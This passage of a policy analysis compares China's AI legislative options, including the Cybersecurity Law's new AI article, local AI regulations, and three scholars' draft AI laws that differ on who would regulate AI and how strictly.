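Zhi is open to a general law, but he thinks the right time depends on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how it is used and how well the existing rules work. These conditions are sensible, but he does not say how to tell when they have been met. Because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers could use the conditions to postpone a law indefinitely.

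Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPC Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation is a worldwide problem and that lawmakers must balance regulating the technology with safeguarding its development.

### The case for a general law

A national law would rank above the departmental rules that now govern AI, so it could set heavier penalties. Zhi himself wants to move the requirements for algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment into higher-ranking legislation in due course, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. A State Council regulation could do part of this, but it would still need support from existing laws.

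Liability is harder to address with narrow rules. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot from one company, built on a model from another, and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. The patient could have a claim against the hospital, the service provider or the model's developer. The CAC's rules mostly set duties for service providers and do not divide responsibility for any resulting harm among all three. Zhi lists clearer liability for developers, providers and users among the priorities for the next three to five years.

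A law could also reduce duplicate duties. A public chatbot now has to go through both ethics review and CAC filing, and a law could specify which assessment counts for which purpose.

To write a comprehensive AI law, lawmakers would have to decide which agency has the final say. Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University Law School, told Legal Daily that the law should concentrate on a general framework, including who makes which decisions and by what procedure. The agencies may find this division of authority the hardest part to agree on, though there is no public evidence that a dispute between them has delayed the bill.

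Zhi's arguments are stronger against a detailed law than against a short one. Differences between industries are a good reason to keep technical requirements out of a general law, but they matter less for liability and the division of authority, which concern every industry. The NDRC's "foundational" law, with narrower rules beneath it, could satisfy both sides if it settled those two questions, but it would add little to what China already has if it contained only principles.

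### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

Meanwhile, the NPC Standing Committee added one article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in amendments passed on 28 October 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the committee's legislative office, said the revision responded to new challenges that AI creates online, according to China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025).

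According to Xinhua (2025), the article tasks the state with supporting basic research and work on important algorithms, building AI infrastructure, improving ethical standards, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety regulation. This gives AI regulation a clear basis in national law, which Zhi considers an advance. But the article does not create new duties for AI companies, define high-risk systems or choose a lead regulator. The amendment separately raised fines for violations of the Cybersecurity Law, and these can apply to AI companies that break the law's general security rules.

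The amendment also shows how quickly the legislature can act once a bill is on its schedule. The Standing Committee listed it for a first review in 2025 and passed it the same year. The committee's own leadership submitted the bill, so it did not have to come from the State Council. A comprehensive AI law could in theory take the same route, although the State Council's plans suggest that the government expects to prepare that law itself.

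### Local AI regulations

Provinces and cities are also making their own rules. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022, before ChatGPT, mainly to help the industry grow. Many more places joined them in 2026, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Outlook. By mid-October, the local legislatures had reached these stages:

| Place | Stage in October 2026 |
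|---|---|
| Guangzhou | Third review expected soon |
| Jiangsu, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen | In first review |
| Hangzhou, Guangdong | Public consultation held; first review expected soon |

The new drafts still have "promotion" in their titles and contain many measures to promote AI, including support for open-source projects, computing power and one-person companies. They also bring together national requirements on safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling. Like the older Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations, they apply stricter controls to riskier uses. Those two regulations require high-risk applications to be assessed in advance, while other applications mainly need disclosure beforehand and supervision afterwards.

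Some drafts go further than the national rules. Under Jiangsu's draft, people affected by algorithmic decisions in healthcare, finance, justice or public administration could ask the AI provider for an explanation they can understand. Hangzhou's draft is meant to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for abusive dismissals, and it requires the government to keep records when AI assists in public decisions. Both Nanjing and Hangzhou would monitor AI's effects on employment and let companies test uncertain new products within set limits.

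These experiments could give national lawmakers the experience Zhi wants them to have. But a company operating across China may have to follow different local rules, and no city can decide for the whole country who is liable when AI causes harm. The experts and local officials interviewed by Outlook want national legislation on liability, citizens' rights and governance across regions. They also want it to establish that AI has no legal personality, so that a person or company is always responsible.

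## Who would regulate AI under the scholars' draft laws?

The government has not published its own draft AI law, but three groups of Chinese academics have written complete drafts to influence it. Their drafts have no legal force. The draft from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, would create a new AI agency. The draft from a group that includes Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law would have existing departments regulate AI under a coordinator. Zhejiang University's team has concentrated on a test for how strictly to regulate each use of AI.

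### The Model Law and its National AI Office

Zhou Hui, deputy director of the CASS office for research on cyber and information law, led the team that wrote the Model Law. The team released version 1.0 in August 2023, two months after the State Council put an AI law on its work plan. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) contains the full text in English.

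Article 12 would put a National AI Office in charge of both developing and managing AI, so the office would have to promote and restrain the same industry, as MIIT does today. Other departments, including military ones, would cooperate within their own responsibilities, and provinces and larger cities would have their own AI authorities. The article does not specify whether the office would report to the State Council, a Party commission or an existing agency. Its Chinese name, 国家人工智能办公室, follows the pattern of the CAC's state name, 国家互联网信息办公室, so the drafters may have had a similar kind of body in mind.

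Article 51 would make the office responsible for writing rules, organising standards, monitoring and auditing AI systems, running systems for risk warnings and emergencies, handling complaints, and investigating violations. Other articles would allow it to summon companies, make them commission outside audits and suspend dangerous activities.

The office's greatest power would be over the negative list, which sets out the AI products and services that need a permit. Everything else would need only filing. The office would take the lead in writing and updating the list, and would have to consider how important a type of AI is to the economy and society and how much harm it could cause if attacked or misused. The draft does not name any products for the list, so the office would decide how far its own licensing power extends.

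For a listed product, a company would need a permit before starting development as well as before offering the product to users. This is a much earlier check than the CAC's filing. The procedure in Articles 24 to 27 has four steps:

1. The company shows that it meets the conditions. It must be a legal entity established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and must have specialist staff, ethics review, technical safeguards and an emergency plan.
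2. It applies with documents that include a security assessment report.
3. The office checks the documents within 10 working days and may ask for corrections.
4. The office decides within 45 days of accepting the application, and can extend this by 10 days. If it refuses, it must give reasons in writing.

A permit would cover only a stated period and scope. If a technical improvement or a new group of users changed the risks, the company would have to apply again. For a developer that updates its models every few months, having to reapply could matter more than the original 45 days.

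A product outside the list would need only a filing after launch, with almost the same deadlines as the CAC's algorithm filing.

The fines are far higher than in the current rules. Under Article 61, a company that refuses to correct a violation could pay up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the maximum is 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue, and the people responsible could each pay up to 1 million yuan. Fifty million yuan is 250 times the highest fine in the CAC's 2026 rule on AI companions.

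### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed

Version 2.0 followed in April 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that it added an expert committee on AI ethics, specific duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for companies that invest in AI safety. They still describe the Model Law as centralised, with one national authority coordinating regulation. Several of their names also appear in version 3.0's list of 30 authors.

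The team published version 3.0 in June 2025. In their summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues keep the negative list and call for "technically capable supervisory bodies". They also propose protecting whistleblowers and checking whether new and existing legal instruments still suit the technology. The summary does not mention a National AI Office. The plural "bodies" is weak evidence of a retreat from a single regulator, because the summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) also refers to "regulatory bodies", and Wang and colleagues found a central authority in that version.

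### The 2024 draft: existing departments under a coordinator

In March 2024, seven experts released a rival draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which CSET translated. Six work at universities, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at CAICT, MIIT's research institute. Her involvement does not make the draft MIIT's position, though a law that left power with the ministries would probably suit MIIT better than one that created a new AI office.

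The chapter on supervision divides authority between two levels. Under Article 58, the state would set up an "overall planning and coordination mechanism" to guide national AI strategy, establish systems for supervising risk, and work out detailed rules on matters such as ethics review and licensing. Under Article 59, the relevant departments of the State Council would supervise AI within their own areas, as would local departments down to county level. The draft calls all these departments "main oversight departments for AI".

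Under Article 60, these departments would write rules for their own industries, organise risk assessments, handle complaints and investigate violations. Article 65 would allow them to question people, copy contracts and accounts, inspect premises and, with approval from the head of the department, seize equipment. Only departments at provincial level or above could impose the highest fine, which is 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

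But the draft does not name any of the "main oversight departments" or the body that would run the coordination mechanism. It also gives no way to decide which department should handle a case that two of them claim.

The problem is greatest for AI that does not belong to one industry. Article 77 requires developers of general-purpose AI, which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive abilities that can be used in many fields, to report their safety assessments to "the main oversight department for AI". For a company that makes a large chatbot model, that department could be either the CAC, because the model produces content, or MIIT, because it is an industrial product.

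The draft also has stricter rules for "critical AI", which includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) Providers would have to register on a national supervision platform within seven working days of learning that their system is critical. Article 62 makes "the State" responsible for identifying critical AI, without naming a department.

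This vagueness may be deliberate. By leaving the departments unnamed, scholars can propose duties and penalties without taking sides between agencies, and the government could name the departments later. But a law with the same wording would leave responsibility as unclear as the 2023 generative AI measures do.

### Zhejiang University's draft: matching systems to tasks

Zhejiang University presented its draft on 24 September 2026. Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reports that the team spent nearly half a year on the draft and cut it from 174 articles to 99. The researchers visited more than 20 companies and spoke to ministries, while also working on two local regulations for Hangzhou.

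The draft's central idea comes from a theory that Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital rule of law, presented at the launch. Sun argues that the danger comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliably it does it and what people ask it to do. The draft rates each of these separately:

| What regulators would rate | Levels | Examples of the criteria |
|---|---|---|
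| Capability (能) | Assistive processing, limited automation, high automation, autonomous execution | Autonomy, access to tools, ability to change its surroundings |
| Reliability (智), which the draft calls "cognitive maturity" | Basic, general, higher, highly controlled | Accuracy, recognition of unusual inputs, ease of human takeover |
| Task impact (事) | Low, general, high | Severity of possible harm, number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible |

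Tasks that involve health, personal freedom, education, jobs, policing or public safety would count as high impact by default. The draft also bans some uses, whatever their rating.

This differs from a negative list, which classifies a product by its type. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay on the same theory in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns that a law organised only around lists of risks could stop reflecting how AI abilities develop. Under the Zhejiang draft, evaluators would assess a particular version of a system for a particular use and setting, and repeat the assessment when the system or the task changed.

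Sun uses medical imaging as an example. If a hospital bought software that marks suspicious spots on chest scans for a doctor to check, the software's capability rating would probably be low, because it only assists the doctor. The task would count as high impact, because it affects patients' health. The decisive rating would be reliability, which depends on how accurate the software is, whether it can detect scans unlike those it was trained on, and how easily the doctor can overrule it.

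The software might pass this test for common diseases but fail it for rare ones. Sun considers AI very good at reviewing many images quickly but limited in its reasoning about difficult cases, so it would be poorly suited to handling those cases alone. He would give a system that performs badly simpler work rather than scrap it.

The same software would meet quite different treatment under the other drafts:

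| Draft | Classification | Main requirements | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Law 1.0 | Depends on whether the negative list includes it | Permit before development if listed; otherwise filing after launch | National AI Office |
| March 2024 draft | Probably critical AI | Risk assessment before launch and every year; medical licences for the user; AI decisions only as a reference for doctors | Probably the health authorities, perhaps with others |
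| Zhejiang draft | High-impact task; other ratings depend on the version and use | Assessment of whether the system suits the task | Not named in Red Star News' account |

Red Star News describes the ratings in detail but does not identify the body that would check them. The choice of body is particularly important for this draft because someone has to decide which of the three scales' 48 possible combinations are mismatches. Sun acknowledges that the team still needs to work out how to test reliability and how large a gap makes a system unsuitable. Until it does, much would depend on the judgement of whoever applies the test.

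The draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026). One assessment could replace several, but only if the CAC, MIIT and the health authorities all accepted its result.

### "Nine dragons governing the water"

In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a collection of short expert responses to the Model Law, Mingli Shi explains why the drafters wanted a single regulator, the National AI Office. Shi uses the traditional image of "nine dragons governing the water" (九龙治水), in which several authorities all claim control of the same thing. One office could apply the same standards everywhere, companies would know whom to ask, and the office would have fewer chances to leave a problem to somebody else. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*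 (2026) also argues that AI risks cross departmental lines, so laws made department by department can easily leave gaps.

Shi agrees with the aim but doubts that creating an office would achieve it. The new office would need explicit powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and the law would also have to limit the authority of the bodies that already deal with AI. Otherwise, Shi argues, the office would struggle even to coordinate them and would become one more agency with overlapping authority.

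The Model Law meets only part of Shi's first condition. The National AI Office could write rules, issue permits, suspend services and impose large fines. Its power to investigate is much less detailed. Version 1.0 has no article on entering premises, copying records or seizing equipment. The 2024 draft, which has no central regulator, gives all three of these investigative powers to separate departments.

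Version 1.0 does even less to meet Shi's second condition. Article 12 preserves the responsibilities of other departments. Articles 39 and 40 require security assessments and ethics reviews under existing national regulations, so companies could still face those procedures on top of the new permit. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which arranged the translation, points out in the same DigiChina forum that the draft does not explain how the negative list would relate to MOST's ethics reviews. Article 70 would let the office order other state bodies to correct a failure to carry out their duties under the law, which could help when an agency does nothing but not much when two agencies both want to act.

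A more basic difficulty, according to Qiheng Chen, is that existing regulators already have authority over some of the problems AI causes, such as threats to privacy and competition, and over the industries that use it. To set the limits of a new office's authority, lawmakers would first have to decide which harms are new and not covered by existing laws, a question Chen says is hotly debated around the world.

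Chen's question helps show that a single regulator would be most useful for large general-purpose models. Health authorities already understand hospitals, so building the same expertise in an AI office just to supervise scanning software would be wasteful. A general-purpose model has no such natural supervisor, because thousands of companies may build different products on it. An office responsible only for these models would have a clearer job than the one in the Model Law and would take less authority from existing ministries.

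徐 and 张 (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, also list the lack of a clearly defined regulator among five problems with China's current AI legislation. They propose closer cooperation between central and local authorities, with a role for other participants, rather than a single regulator.

### The test of the Personal Information Protection Law

China has already tried a compromise between one regulator and many. Before the Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021, the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua and others called for a new agency to protect personal data. The legislature instead gave the CAC the job of coordinating and let other departments keep their own powers.

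In August 2023, Shi still considered supervision fragmented, with the market regulator, MIIT, the police and industry regulators all having a share. A later case suggests that this has continued. According to Procuratorate Daily, the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau found in September 2025 that a company supplying training data for AI models had processed people's facial data without the required impact assessment. The local police punished the company and ordered it to correct the problem.

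The case also makes fragmentation look less harmful than the image of nine dragons suggests, because a regulator did catch the company. Overlapping powers can give the authorities several chances to notice a violation, but companies may not know whose interpretation of the rules they have to follow.

The law is a closer precedent for the 2024 draft than for the Model Law. It has almost the same structure as the draft, with a coordinator above departments that have their own powers, but it names the coordinator. If the CAC could not unify supervision with a clear legal mandate, the draft's unnamed "mechanism" would probably do no better unless it could settle disputes and give binding instructions. China did not create a body for personal data equivalent to a National AI Office with its own permits and fines, so the precedent cannot show that such an office would fail. It does support Shi's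 warning that a coordinating role is not enough.

### How well do scholars' drafts predict official law?

The history of the personal information law also shows that a scholars' draft can differ greatly from the law that is eventually passed. At the request of a government office, Zhou Hanhua's team produced a draft in 2005, but the official effort then stalled for years. By the time it resumed in the late 2010s, technology and the law had changed so much that the draft was no longer suitable. Graham Webster writes in his introduction to the DigiChina forum that little of it is visible in the 2021 law.

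Yet Wang and colleagues cite the same law as a case in which experts "substantially shaped" Chinese legislation. The two accounts are compatible because scholars can influence a law by advising officials, explaining foreign models and keeping a subject on the agenda, even if the legislature uses almost none of their wording. Webster adds that some scholars' drafts do contribute directly to official ones.

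The AI drafts have some advantages over the 2005 text. Zhou Hui's team has revised the Model Law several times, so it is less likely to go out of date in the same way. The Zhejiang team's work on Hangzhou's regulations may let it influence local rules well before there is a national law. The drafters of the rival texts also talk to each other. Zhou Hui, Zhang Linghan and most of Zhang's co-drafters contributed to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium on the case for an AI law. Its editors described faster legislation as the mainstream academic view but found considerable disagreement over the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

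The features the drafts share are the best candidates for an official text. The Model Law and the 2024 draft both allow fines of up to 50 million yuan and propose trial schemes in which companies can test products under supervision. All three teams want stricter rules for AI that could do more harm. None of these ideas requires a ministry to give up authority.

The drafts are a much poorer guide to who will regulate AI. Precedent goes against the scholars who want a new body, since they asked for a data protection agency and got a coordinating role for the CAC instead. China's leaders have also tended to create and rearrange agencies through general Party and government reorganisations, as they did with the National Data Administration in 2023. They could create a National AI Office the same way, before an AI law or without one. If the official bill keeps the existing agencies, its clause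 on supervision will probably look more like the 2024 draft's, with at least one important change: the government will have to decide whether to name the coordinator.
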